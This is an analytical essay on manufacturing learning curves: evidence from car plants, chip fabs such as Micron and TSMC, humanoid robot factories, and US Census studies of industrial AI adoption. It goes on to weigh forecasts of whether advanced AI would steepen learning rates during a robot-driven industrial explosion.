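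There is also some reason to expect design tools to help less with robots than with chips. Whitney argues that machines handling a lot of power can't keep their parts independent. This applies to a walking robot, because every added gram makes the leg motors work harder. Software can find a lighter leg, but the leg's weight and the motor that lifts it will still depend on each other.

### What a car plant learned, and where the knowledge went

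When only the workers know what they have learned about assembling a product, the plant loses that knowledge when they leave, and every new worker has to learn it again. Building the knowledge into the plant's tools, instructions and layout gives new workers most of it on their first day.

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed data from one assembly plant of a major car maker to track learning in hundreds of separate processes along the line. They found that workers were an important channel through which the plant acquired knowledge, but that most of the knowledge did not stay with them. That fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For instance, a worker might report that a bolt is hard to reach. Once engineers have changed the fixture, everyone who later works at that station benefits, even those who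 never knew about the problem.

This is one plant in one industry, and it evidently had good systems for capturing what workers noticed. Hatch and Dyer report that chipmakers' results depended more on their people. In aircraft production, *Learning and Forgetting* found that experience fades over time and that unit cost doesn't reliably fall with cumulative output as Wright's law predicts.

Forgetting can flatten a learning curve completely. If a factory makes 100 aircraft a year and loses 30% of its accumulated experience each year, its experience levels off at the equivalent of about 333 aircraft, and unit cost stops falling. At a 20% learning rate, its aircraft would cost about 30% less after ten years without forgetting than with it, and the gap would keep widening. A factory like this has much more to gain than the car plant from software that preserves experience.

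### When robots do the assembly

Once one robot can grip a part reliably, the factory can copy the files that store this skill to every similar robot, including new ones, whereas each human worker has to develop the skill separately. A firm can therefore open a second factory, or add a night shift, without a learning period for each new assembler.

Copying could even raise the learning rate for one part of the cost. When a firm grows by hiring, its new workers start with little experience, so higher output alone doesn't make the average worker more skilled. When it grows by adding robots with shared software, every robot draws on the experience of the whole fleet, which grows with output. But this applies only to costs that depend on the assembler's skill. If those are 10% of a product's cost, halving them saves 5%. Robots also have a physical limit on speed, and if other plants resemble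 the one that Levitt and colleagues studied, workers never held most of the knowledge.

A plant that used robots for assembly would still have to find better methods, such as a different order of assembly or a fixture that holds the part at a better angle. Workers now supply many of the clues that lead to these improvements. A robot can record every attempt, including force and timing, which a person can't do, but it won't report that a part arrived slightly greasy unless a sensor detects the grease and someone has programmed the software to flag it.

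Identical robots make some experiments much easier. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new way of gripping a part raises the success rate from 98% to 98.5%. By the rule used earlier for wafers, they need about 11,000 attempts with each grip. Fifteen robots that take 37.5 seconds per attempt would finish in about 15 hours, and a thousand robots in about 14 minutes. A fab would wait weeks for a comparable result. The test is this quick only because the new grip is a software change. Engineers would have to build a new fixture, or order a new part from the supplier, before they could test it.

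Unlike workers, who make different mistakes, machines that run copies of the same software all make the same ones, so a bad update could stop a whole plant at once. Factories will probably try each update on a few machines first, which makes copying a little slower.

### Robot factories in late 2026

Several companies now say they can build humanoid robots in the thousands. People's Daily's *Automated humanoids production line in place* describes a line in Foshan, in southern China, run by the robot maker Leju and the equipment maker Dongfang Precision. The line can build over 10,000 robots a year, or one every 30 minutes, and machines do 92% of the key processes. According to Fox News, it has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps, and the company claims it produces over 50% more than older methods. If that means 50% more robots from the same people and equipment, the result is a one-time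 drop of a third in assembly cost per robot.

UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 that is meant to make more than 10,000 legged and wheeled robots a year, according to *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026), a French summary of Chinese reports. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has started making its Optimus robot in Fremont and that Elon Musk said customers could receive robots in 2027.

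These are mostly companies' own statements about capacity, and a factory can run far below capacity. The automation figure for Foshan refers to vision systems, force-controlled tools and automatic carts on a purpose-built line, not to humanoid robots building humanoid robots. Car plants use the same kind of equipment.

Humanoids that work in factories mostly move things. The most detailed account is City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, which describes a Chinese plant that makes wheel bearings for cars. There, 15 of Leju's Kuavo robots load and unload parts at 15 workstations. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, a skilled worker about 15, and a fixed robot arm as little as 10, so a humanoid needs about 20 hours to do what a skilled worker does in an eight-hour shift. The plant uses humanoids because it switches products often, and a fixed arm can't adapt directly when the tooling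 changes.

The robots succeed more than 98% of the time. At exactly 98%, each robot would fail about once every half hour of continuous work. In a year they worked around 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts. That is about one part per minute of work if the hours are the total for all the robots, and far fewer if they are hours per robot. Either way, this is closer to an extended trial than to full production.

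Learning to grip the parts took about 15,000 training attempts. That is 1,000 each for 15 robots but would be only 15 each for a thousand, so copying the skill between robots could greatly reduce the training each one needs. But the skill did not transfer cleanly from the laboratory to the plant, where oil on the floor, people walking past and changing light interfered, and the robots needed data from the production line. If every new plant has its own version of these problems, robots will need some retraining at each one. According to the article's forecast, wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car production will remain out of reach for at least another eight years.

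Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO will also take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots for its warehouses over four years, if trials succeed.

Rising output may soon allow a first reasonable estimate of the learning rate for humanoids themselves. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to grow from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. Ignoring robots made before 2025, cumulative output would double a little more than twice in 2026. A 20% learning rate would cut cost by about 38% over that year, and the 50% rate that ARK Invest assumes would cut it by about 78%. The gap is wide enough to show up even in rough price data, if someone tracks one model of fixed capability and allows for firms that sell below cost to win customers.

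## What AI has measurably changed in yield, cost and productivity

Chipmakers now report faster ramps and give AI part of the credit, and economists have measured what happened when ordinary American factories adopted it. None of these figures shows whether AI made factories improve faster with experience (a steeper learning curve) or gave them a one-time gain (a lower curve), mainly because they leave out how much each factory had already made.

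### What a proper test needs

To find out whether AI has steepened a learning curve, an analyst needs a factory's unit cost at each level of cumulative output, from several doublings before the factory adopted AI to several doublings afterwards. Defect density, the number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre of wafer, would also do. The analyst can then fit one formula to the whole record:

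log(cost) = a − α·log(Q) − s·T − m·T·log(Q/Q₀)

T is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards, and Q₀ is cumulative output on the day of adoption. The one-time shift is s, and the change in slope is m, since the learning exponent rises from α to α + m.

The illustrative table below shows how long such a record has to be. Every factory in it has a cost of 100 just before adoption.

| Doublings of output since adoption | No AI, 20% learning rate | One-time saving of 20%, same learning rate | No immediate saving, learning rate rises to 25% |
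|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 64 | 75 |
| 2 | 64 | 51 | 56 |
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 42 |
| 4 | 41 | 33 | 32 |
| 5 | 33 | 26 | 24 |

The factory with the one-time saving stays ahead for three doublings, and after five the two costs still differ by only about a tenth.

The analyst also needs a comparison group of similar factories that adopted AI later or not at all. Machines and materials improve every year, and without a comparison the formula would credit AI with all of those gains. The best test would compare several fabs that run the same process and receive the software at different times. TSMC could try this, since it planned to have five fabs ramping its 2-nanometre process in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026). But fabs in one company share what they learn, so the ones without the software would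 improve too, and the test would understate the software's effect.

Chipmakers have the data to test whether AI raises learning rates, and the test could be quick because output doubles rapidly during a production ramp. But they don't publish most of what the learning-rate formula requires.

### Faster ramps at Micron and TSMC

Micron's claims come mostly from statements to investors, including Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). S&P Global (2026) summarises a later talk by Micron's head of operations. TSMC presents its yield figures at technology symposiums. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports these figures, as does AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* for an older process. In the table, 1γ is Micron's newest generation of DRAM, and HBM is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside AI processors. N7, N5, N3 and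 N2 are TSMC process generations, from oldest to newest.

| Product | Claim | Compared with | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron 1γ | Reached mature yields "50% faster" | The previous generation | Micron's chief executive, September 2025 |
| Micron 1γ | Volume is growing faster | All earlier Micron generations | Micron, March 2026 |
| Micron HBM4 | Ramping at about twice the pace | HBM3E in stacks of 12 chips | Micron's head of operations, May 2026, via S&P Global |
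| TSMC N5 | Lower defect density at the same stage | N7 | TSMC, via AnandTech |
| TSMC N2 | Lower defect density two quarters before mass production | N3, N5 and N7 | TSMC, via Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC N2 | Better yield learning curve | N3 | TSMC, April 2026, via TechNode |

Every speaker in the table works for the company that made the chips, and they all measure speed in calendar time. Using calendar time is the main obstacle to treating their claims as evidence about learning rates. Suppose a process matures after 100,000 wafers. A company that starts 10,000 wafers a month reaches that point in ten months, and one that starts 15,000 a month reaches it in under seven. The second company ramps 50% faster, although both learned the same amount from each wafer.

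Micron's volume grew unusually fast, which may explain some of the speed at which yields matured. But Micron made its yield claim in September 2025, when 1γ was earning its first revenue from a large data-centre customer, and it did not expect 1γ to supply most of its DRAM until the second half of 2026. If yields matured that early, volume probably explains only part of the gain. Micron could settle the question by publishing how many wafers each generation took to reach the same yield.

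New equipment is another possible cause. Micron's 1γ process uses extreme-ultraviolet lithography, whose much shorter wavelength lets it print some patterns in one pass instead of several. Fewer steps mean fewer chances for defects, whether or not AI is used.

Micron credits AI but doesn't say how much AI contributed. In the September remarks, it said its fabs had analysed five times as many wafer images as a year earlier and doubled the useful data they collected from machines. It said both improve yield. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) adds that AI has halved the time to find the root cause of a problem "in cases", and claims faster yield ramps in each of four successive DRAM generations. Tom's Hardware's *Micron samples ground-breaking EUV-based memory* quotes the chief executive also calling the previous generation's ramp a "record pace". If ramps have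 become faster for four generations in a row, the latest record continues a trend, and AI's share is whatever it added to that trend.

The cost figures are much less dramatic. Micron said its all-in DRAM costs, apparently per bit, fell by a low single-digit percentage in fiscal 2025. If the fall was 3% and cumulative bits grew by 20%, roughly the industry's growth in annual output, the learning rate across all generations would be about 11%. That is probably too low, because Micron was also shifting towards HBM, and it estimates that a bit of HBM uses as much manufacturing capacity as three bits of ordinary DRAM. If HBM went from 2% to 6% of all bits and cost three times as much per bit, average cost would rise by nearly 8% even if no product became more expensive. A reported fall of 3% would then mean that the cost of each product fell by about 10%, a learning rate of 33%. Without the product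 mix, Micron's figure can't show whether learning was slow or fast that year.

Prices aren't a useful measure of learning either. A memory shortage pushed Micron's DRAM prices up by about 20% in one quarter of late 2025, and the company's gross margin was forecast to rise from 41% in fiscal 2025 to 81% in the spring quarter of 2026. A learning rate calculated from those prices would be negative.

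Other claims from the industry are estimates of what AI could do. In Semiconductor Digest, Blyler reports a talk by Daniel Burlingame, who runs a fab for the chipmaker Analog Devices. Burlingame said that engineers investigate a lot that loses 30% of its yield but not the small losses in ordinary lots, and that AI that compares combinations of machines could recover 5% on every lot. That would be a valuable one-time gain, but he gave no before-and-after yields. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, an executive at the materials supplier Merck KGaA says that, by initial estimates, the company's algorithms can halve the number of wafers needed to develop a material.

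### Defect density from one generation to the next

Defect density is better evidence than ramp speed because it doesn't depend on the chip's size or price. AnandTech reports that N7 had 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began. If defects land at random, that gives a yield of 91% for a chip of one square centimetre and 58% for a large processor of six square centimetres. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, which AnandTech treats as the limit for a good process, the yields are 61% and 5%.

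TSMC's N7, N5, N3 and N2 generations began volume production between 2018 and 2025, while machine learning was spreading through its fabs. The published curves don't consistently show each generation's defect density falling faster than the last one's, as one might expect if the software were steepening the learning curve. According to Tom's Hardware, N7 improved gradually, and N5, which entered production in 2020, had the sharpest early fall. N2 started with more defects than N5 and then declined along much the same path as N3. The article also reports that N2's defects fell faster than those of its predecessors before mass production, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to N3. Its chart is an AI-generated redrawing of TSMC's slide, so slopes measured from it would be unreliable.

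Even the original slide has time on its horizontal axis. With five fabs ramping at once, N2 will accumulate wafers quickly in 2026, and that alone could steepen its curve against time. TSMC itself credits production volume and product variety. More customers had submitted finished designs for N2 than for earlier generations at the same stage. Each design uses the process a little differently, so greater variety exposes more kinds of fault per wafer. In Novikov's model, where a factory learns by encountering faults, that would raise learning per unit even without AI.

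Process difficulty also changes between generations. N2 is TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors. If it had as many defects as N3 at the same stage, better tools may have compensated for a harder process, or the new transistor may have been easier to make than expected.

TSMC could reduce this ambiguity by publishing defects per layer. Suppose an older process has 60 critical layers, a newer one has 80, and both have 0.10 defects per square centimetre at the same cumulative output. The newer process then has a quarter fewer defects per layer. That would be progress, but it would show only that the learning curve is lower, not that it is steeper. If the curve were steeper, the gap in defects per layer would widen with each doubling of output.

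### American factories that adopted AI

The broadest evidence comes from outside chipmaking. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two Census Bureau datasets. One is a mandatory 2021 survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, with questions that team members helped write. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and the team then tracked their growth to 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and few of those used it heavily.

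The index of AI use combines each plant's answers. The table shows how results differ between plants, or firms, that are one standard deviation apart on this index.

| Comparison | Result with more AI |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, adjusted only for other analytics software | Value added 10% higher |
| The same plants, adjusted for size, industry, management, equipment and other factors | Productivity 1.3% lower |
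| The same plants, using a natural experiment | Productivity 44% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Productivity about 2% lower |
| Growth of surviving firms, 2017–2021 | Employment up 0.8% and sales per worker up 0.3%, relative to other firms |

Simple comparisons mislead because large plants use more AI and also produce more. In the first row, the advantage associated with AI nearly vanished once the team adjusted for size and industry.

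The 44% loss needs more careful interpretation. Plants that choose AI may differ from others in ways no survey records, so the team used a factor expected to affect productivity only through AI use, which was whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name this barrier used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and had about 6% lower value added per worker. The method attributes the whole 6% gap to the extra AI use and divides it by 0.083 to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. Adding controls for equipment gives the 44% estimate.

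Dividing by such a small number multiplies any error by twelve. A manager who names expertise as the obstacle may have thought harder about AI than one who names cost, and may also run a better plant. If that plant were 1% more productive, the method would show an apparent productivity loss from AI of about 11%. The team found no significant link between the answer and productivity in two groups where the answer didn't predict AI use, workshops that make custom orders and firms with a single plant. That is reassuring, but the margins of error still allow for a difference of a few percent.

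McElheran and colleagues say the large estimate applies only to marginal adopters, about 3% of the sample, and they don't present it as definitive. The Census Bureau's summary of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* uses the phrase "causal evidence", which doesn't appear in the abstract of the December 2025 version. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the typical adopter.

The losses were concentrated in older plants, which had the most experience to lose. In plants at least 25 years old, AI adoption was associated with a large drop in structured management, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers and making sure everyone knows the production targets. That drop accounts for an estimated half of the productivity loss in those plants. In the car plant Levitt and colleagues studied, practices like these turned workers' observations into lasting improvements.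 If lower productivity means proportionally higher cost, a 2% loss on a 20% learning curve is equivalent to losing about 6% of the factory's accumulated production experience. The 44% figure would be equivalent to losing more than 80%.

After adopting AI, plants also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people, which is consistent with production lines being reorganised. But the team estimates that plants that didn't use AI themselves had about 40% higher labour productivity when other plants in the same firm did, although this estimate relies on the same kind of natural experiment and has the same weaknesses.

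The data show a small later recovery. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, especially young ones. But their sales per worker rose by only 0.3% relative to other firms, while the earlier productivity loss was about 2%. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the average adopter had not made up its loss by 2021. The researchers can't say when firms broke even because they don't know the year each one adopted AI. The growth figures also include only firms that survived, and the researchers suspect that this and similar problems make the figures somewhat too favourable.

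A dip in productivity followed by a recovery can easily look like a higher learning rate. Suppose a factory's cost is 100 when it adopts AI, rises to 120 during the disruption, and returns to its old 20% learning curve by the time output has doubled twice. Its cost is then 64, the same as it would have been without AI. An analyst who starts measuring during the disruption sees cost fall from 120 to 64 and calculates a learning rate of 27%. This is another reason a test has to begin well before adoption.

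These results may not carry over to fabs. Losses were smaller in plants that make few products in a continuous flow, where software has more repetition to learn from. Fabs have also collected detailed data for decades, and the surveys predate the spread of large language models. McElheran and colleagues expect digital tools to avoid some of the limits of learning by doing, because software doesn't tire and can be copied at little cost, but they didn't measure cumulative output, so they didn't test this.

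### Earlier waves of computing

Fabs have adopted new kinds of computation before. Statistical process control, which grew out of control charts developed at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s, plots measurements over time and flags any that stray too far from normal. In 1977, Stanford engineers released SUPREM, an early simulator of chip manufacturing. Fabs built for larger wafers since about 2000 move them on overhead tracks, and software assigns each lot to its next machine.

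Nobody has shown that AI raised the learning rate, though the data are too poor to rule it out. Estimates fell from 28% for all integrated circuits in an earlier period to Irwin and Klenow's 20% for memory chips in the next, but they cover different products and use different methods, so the drop is weak evidence that learning slowed. Irwin and Klenow's data also end in 1992, before the most automated fabs existed.

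Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort that kept transistor density growing by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of skilled workers, and found that this effort rose more than eighteenfold. The measure includes what chipmakers spend on computers for their engineers, but not the improvement in what each dollar of computing can do. Although the engineers' tools became vastly better, each unit of research achieved less every year. Either the tools helped little, or they helped a lot and the problems got harder even faster. In either case, decades of better computing went into keeping the pace of density growth steady.

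Their formula also gives the effect of a new tool that makes research effort twice as productive and then stops improving. The illustration assumes that density grows 35% a year and research effort 7% a year, both compounded continuously.

| Years after the tool arrives | Annual growth in density | Density compared with no tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1 times |
| 5 | 54% | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 47% | 7.7 times |
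| 20 | 40% | 17 times |
| Long run | 35% | 32 times |

The tool eventually adds about ten years' worth of progress, but the growth rate gradually returns to where it began. Someone looking only at the first decade could think the acceleration was permanent. Keeping density growth at 70% would require research effort to grow by 14% a year instead of 7%. The formula describes transistor density, not cost, and assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate, so the numbers are only a guide to how slowly a one-time gain fades.

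One reasonable objection to this precedent is that earlier tools left the engineering to people. A control chart shows that something has gone wrong, but an engineer has to work out what. A simulator computes only what an engineer sets it up to compute. Research effort could therefore grow only as fast as companies could hire and pay engineers. If AI did the engineering, research effort could grow with the supply of computing, and the effects of earlier tools would be a poor guide to AI's.

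In the fabs that have described their work, AI has not yet taken over that role. At Burlingame's fab, according to Blyler, language models read the machines' error logs and rank the causes of breakdowns, and the staff do the repairs. He also described how his engineers, without AI, traced a leaking diode to a combination of leftover nitride, a cleaning step and the settings of a later implant. He believes AI would have made this much faster, but that is a guess about one case. Micron says that over 80% of its professional staff use generative AI, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their work they hand over to it.

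If software did 80% of an engineer's work instantly and people did the other 20%, each engineer could handle at most five times as many problems. This would be another one-time rise in research effort. Effort would keep growing faster than before only if the share of work left to people kept shrinking.

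## Would advanced AI cause a jump in learning rates?

In today's fabs and factories, people do most of the engineering and AI helps them. The strongest claims about learning rates concern a future in which AI does all of the engineering and robots do the physical work. Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build more robots and more factories, and each round costs less than the last. How fast this happens depends heavily on the learning rate.

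### What ordinary learning curves already imply

Forethought expects the process to start with AI directing human workers through phones or other sensors, planning their work and reorganising their firms. It roughly estimates a tenfold rise in physical output, with a factor of two from workers performing like their best colleagues, three from better-run firms, and another two from office workers moving into manual jobs. These are one-time gains, because people can only work so efficiently.

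Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Two rough calculations suggest how fast their number would double with today's machinery. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of their buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one year or less. The second calculation assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive as an average worker. The robot would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building factories very quickly costs more, which raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, but free engineering by AI lowers it to about one year.

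*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also concludes from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its first calculation, so this is not independent support.

Growth speeds up from there because each robot takes less work to make. If that work halves, the same number of robots can make twice as many in the same time. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. It takes this range from historical learning rates for other products.

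The learning rate matters so much because it determines how quickly doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes a year and the learning rate is r, the second takes 1 − r years, the third (1 − r)² years, and so on. These times add up to 1/r years, so at a 20% learning rate infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, so the table shows how long the robots would take to reach a doubling time of one month.

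| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Increase in the number of robots | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (five doublings to halve cost) | 18 | 250,000 times | 7.1 |
| 20% | 11 | 2,250 times | 4.6 |
| 30% | 7 | 125 times | 3.1 |
| 50% (one doubling to halve cost) | 3.6 | 12 times | 1.8 |

This simplified version of the forecast assumes that every robot makes more robots, that all other machinery gets cheaper at the same pace, and that materials never run short. Forethought instead bases its maximum speed on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so very small machines might one day double as quickly. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the natural resource limits that might prevent them.

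### Would a superintelligence learn on a steeper curve?

All of this assumes that AI learns from production on the same curve as people. Critics of the forecast find that odd because a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, should need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience to make the same improvement. It would then need fewer doublings of output to halve the cost, so the historical range of learning rates would be too pessimistic.

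Defenders of the forecast reply that learning more from each robot doesn't change the slope. If people would have reached one-month doublings after making 100 billion robots, a superintelligence that learns ten times as much per robot would reach them after 10 billion. The cost per robot drops when AI takes over, then keeps falling at the old learning rate. The defenders are right under the search model, which gives the same one-time shift.

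They also overstate how quickly the gain would arrive. They say that the first doubling of output after the takeover would multiply effective experience by 20. But the robots made before the takeover were learned from at only the human rate. If those robots count as 1 unit of experience, the next equal batch adds 10, because the AI learns ten times as much from each robot, and the total is 11. It would be 20 only if the AI could also learn ten times as much from the old production records, which depends on what the factory recorded.

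Even at 11, the gain is large. With a 20% learning rate and a first doubling of one year, the one-time gain cuts the time robots in the simplified forecast take to reach one-month doublings from 4.6 years to about 2.6. A lasting rise in the learning rate to 30%, with no one-time gain, cuts it to 3.1 years. So a tenfold one-time gain would speed up this stage of an industrial explosion more than a permanent ten-point rise in the learning rate. The higher learning rate has the larger effect only if growth continues for much longer.

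The critics next imagine ten-year-olds running a robot company with their parents' money. If intelligence only shifts the curve, the children would need, say, ten times as much output as a good engineering firm to reach the same cost, and would then be exactly as good as the firm had been. That is hard to believe. The defenders accept this, but think the children would get stuck. They might never build a working robot, or its price might stop falling at some very high level, after which more output would teach them nothing.

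A plateau of that kind differs from a flatter slope. If people eventually hit one and AI doesn't, AI's advantage in learning per unit grows without limit, even though AI is still on the ordinary curve. Suppose human engineers can't get a robot below 20% of its starting cost. At a 20% learning rate, they reach that floor after about seven doublings and stay there. After fourteen doublings, an AI system on the same curve has cut the cost to about 4% of the starting cost. An observer who saw only AI still learning might conclude that it had a higher learning rate, but its rate would be 20% throughout.

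It is unclear whether people are near a plateau in chips or robots. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast costs well for most of their technologies, so plateaus were evidently uncommon within the range of output they studied. Bloom and colleagues showed that chip research has become much harder, but transistor density kept rising as long as the industry added researchers. Cumulative output of humanoid robots has doubled too few times for anyone to have found a plateau yet.

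The critics also predict that the slope would differ between car companies if anyone collected the data. Dutton and Thomas support them, concluding that the slope depends partly on how a firm behaves. But the defenders can explain such differences as the temporary steepening that follows a one-time gain, so the comparison would need companies whose records cover many doublings.

### Why the advantage would have to keep growing

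The defenders' best argument is that a permanently steeper curve requires AI's learning advantage over people to keep growing, and they see no reason why it would. Suppose people learn at 20% and AI at 30%, and AI starts out learning ten times as much per unit. For both rates to hold, AI's advantage has to grow about fourfold with each tenfold rise in output. After output has grown about 2,200 times, AI has to learn 1,000 times as much per unit as people would.

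The critics answer that ratios this extreme already exist. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge that carries a hundred men on the first attempt. People without their knowledge of physics could have built one too, but perhaps only after a thousand bridges that broke or used too much rope. A food company that detects a toxin in a new product adds a cooking step at once, whereas traditional cultures might have taken many generations to arrive at the same step by accident.

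Both examples depend on knowledge that someone had already gathered. The bridge engineers know how strong rope is and how loads add up. Chipmakers have no complete theory of how a fab's 500 steps affect one another. An AI system could therefore design a good process on the first attempt only to the extent that it could work out that theory or had learned it from earlier chips. A robot arm is closer to the rope bridge, because the strength of a beam and the torque of a motor follow from well-known physics. However, the wear on a gear after a year in a dusty warehouse is much harder to predict.

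The defenders' clearest example of a very large gain is science itself. Once people learned to run controlled experiments, each trial taught them far more than before. AI might find a similar improvement in research methods, perhaps one that teaches 10,000 times as much per trial. If the whole gain arrived at once, a 20% learning rate implies that cost would fall to about 5% of its previous level, and later learning would continue at 20%. If the gain arrived gradually while output grew 10,000-fold, the learning rate would be 36% for thirteen doublings and then return to 20%.

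Thirteen doublings would take the world from 100,000 humanoid robots to about 800 million. A gain that lasts that long is as good as a permanent one for forecasting the industrial explosion, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The practical questions are how many large gains in research method remain, and whether the next one arrives before the last one wears off.

### Experience before production

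In the Wall Street Journal essay *AI and the Learning Curve*, Rosenthal and Zuckerman (2025) make the bolder claim that with existing AI, the learning curve "doesn't only steepen. It collapses." Wright's law assumes that experience follows production, and they think AI reverses the order because a company can simulate its operations millions of times before it ships a single box.

The formula gives a different result. Suppose simulation provides as much experience as building 1,000 real units before production begins, the learning rate is 20%, and the starting cost without simulation is 100.

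| Units made | Cost without simulation | Cost with simulation first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 48 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 23 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The company that simulates first saves nearly 90% on its first unit. Its unit cost then barely changes for the next hundred units, so its measured learning rate is close to zero, and after 10,000 units its cost advantage has almost disappeared. Experience gained before production lowers and flattens the cost curve, which benefits the company. A high learning rate is therefore not always a sign of good engineering, because a company can have one simply by starting production with very little knowledge.

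The claim that this experience comes "at no real cost" holds better for supply chains than for fabs. Rosenthal and Zuckerman's examples are supply-chain decisions, such as how much warehouse space to rent and how to route deliveries. These depend on distances, volumes and prices that a company can look up, so a simulation can be quite accurate. Simulations of a fab are imperfect, and running them more times soon stops adding useful experience. Micron uses AI throughout its fabs, and its 1γ memory still needed a ramp. If a million simulated units gave a chipmaker as much experience as a million real ones, the first unit of a new product would cost about 1% of what it does now, and no chipmaker has reported anything like that.

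### Research that grows faster than output

The strongest argument for a lasting rise in learning rates requires only that research keep growing faster than production throughout the period measured, even if AI is no better at learning from each unit produced.

AI labour could cause a jump in learning rates because it could grow quickly. According to *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen about tenfold a year since 2022, while the hardware that runs models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a lower figure for efficiency gains, with the number of models that fit on a given set of chips more than tripling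 each year over the past five years. With the same hardware growth, the number of AI workers would grow about 7.5-fold a year.

The two-factor learning curve shows what such growth might do. The table uses the exponents Klaassen and colleagues estimated for wind farms, 0.08 for output and 0.19 for research. Each entry is the learning rate an analyst would measure by comparing cost with output alone.

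| Time for output to double | AI research grows 25-fold a year | AI research grows 7.5-fold a year | Research grows only as fast as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 49% | 35% | 17% |
| 6 months | 30% | 22% | 17% |
| 3 months | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| 1 month | 10% | 8% | 17% |

The most convincing case for a jump is the first stage of a robot economy, when output doubles every year and the learning rate could double or nearly triple. But a higher learning rate makes output grow faster, which shrinks the gain. Once the number of robots doubles every three months, even 25-fold growth in research barely keeps the learning rate above its old level.

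A robot economy would also make more chips, so the computing available for research should grow at least as fast as the number of robots. If computing keeps pace with output and AI models become ten times cheaper to run each year, the learning rate is about 46% when output doubles every year and 20% when it doubles every month. The rise therefore lasts as long as AI software improves quickly compared with how fast factories grow. These percentages are based on a small sample of European wind farms, so they are a much better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

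Research labour could grow much faster than it has in the past and still grow more slowly than the number of robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that total research labour will grow far faster than before even if AI progress slows 100-fold, but the comparison is with a past in which the number of human researchers rose slowly. Dividing the exponential rate of a 25-fold annual growth trend by 100 leaves growth of about 3% a year. If the number of robots doubled every year, research per robot would fall.

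A bigger problem is that research needs physical inputs as well as thinking. Research spending on wind turbines, for example, paid for both engineers and test turbines. Suppose half of research depends on AI labour and half on physical experiments, which grow only as fast as output. With yearly doublings and 25-fold growth in AI labour, the learning rate is 35% instead of 49%. If every research result needs its own physical experiment, the rate stays at 17% however many AI researchers there are.

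Experiments must limit the growth of useful chip research well before AI labour does. In the model that Bloom and colleagues fitted to transistor density, density eventually grows about five times as fast as research effort. If AI labour were the only input and research effort could grow 25-fold a year, or 4.6 doublings, density would eventually double 23 times a year. That is about six doublings in the 14 weeks that an advanced wafer may spend in the fab, and no process could improve that much before its first wafer was finished.

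80,000 Hours describes estimates suggesting that AI software research may be productive enough for better AI to keep producing still better AI. Those estimates are about algorithms, which researchers can test on a computer in hours or days, so they can't simply be applied to a factory process.

### A forecast from inside a fab

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has made a much lower forecast. If AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed starting tomorrow, he estimates that the world's chipmaking capacity would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 7%. Capacity for the most advanced chips would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year, instead of 14%. That is a 20% to 30% relative increase in both growth rates. He is 70% to 80% confident in his account of the bottlenecks and calls the numbers a guess from experience.

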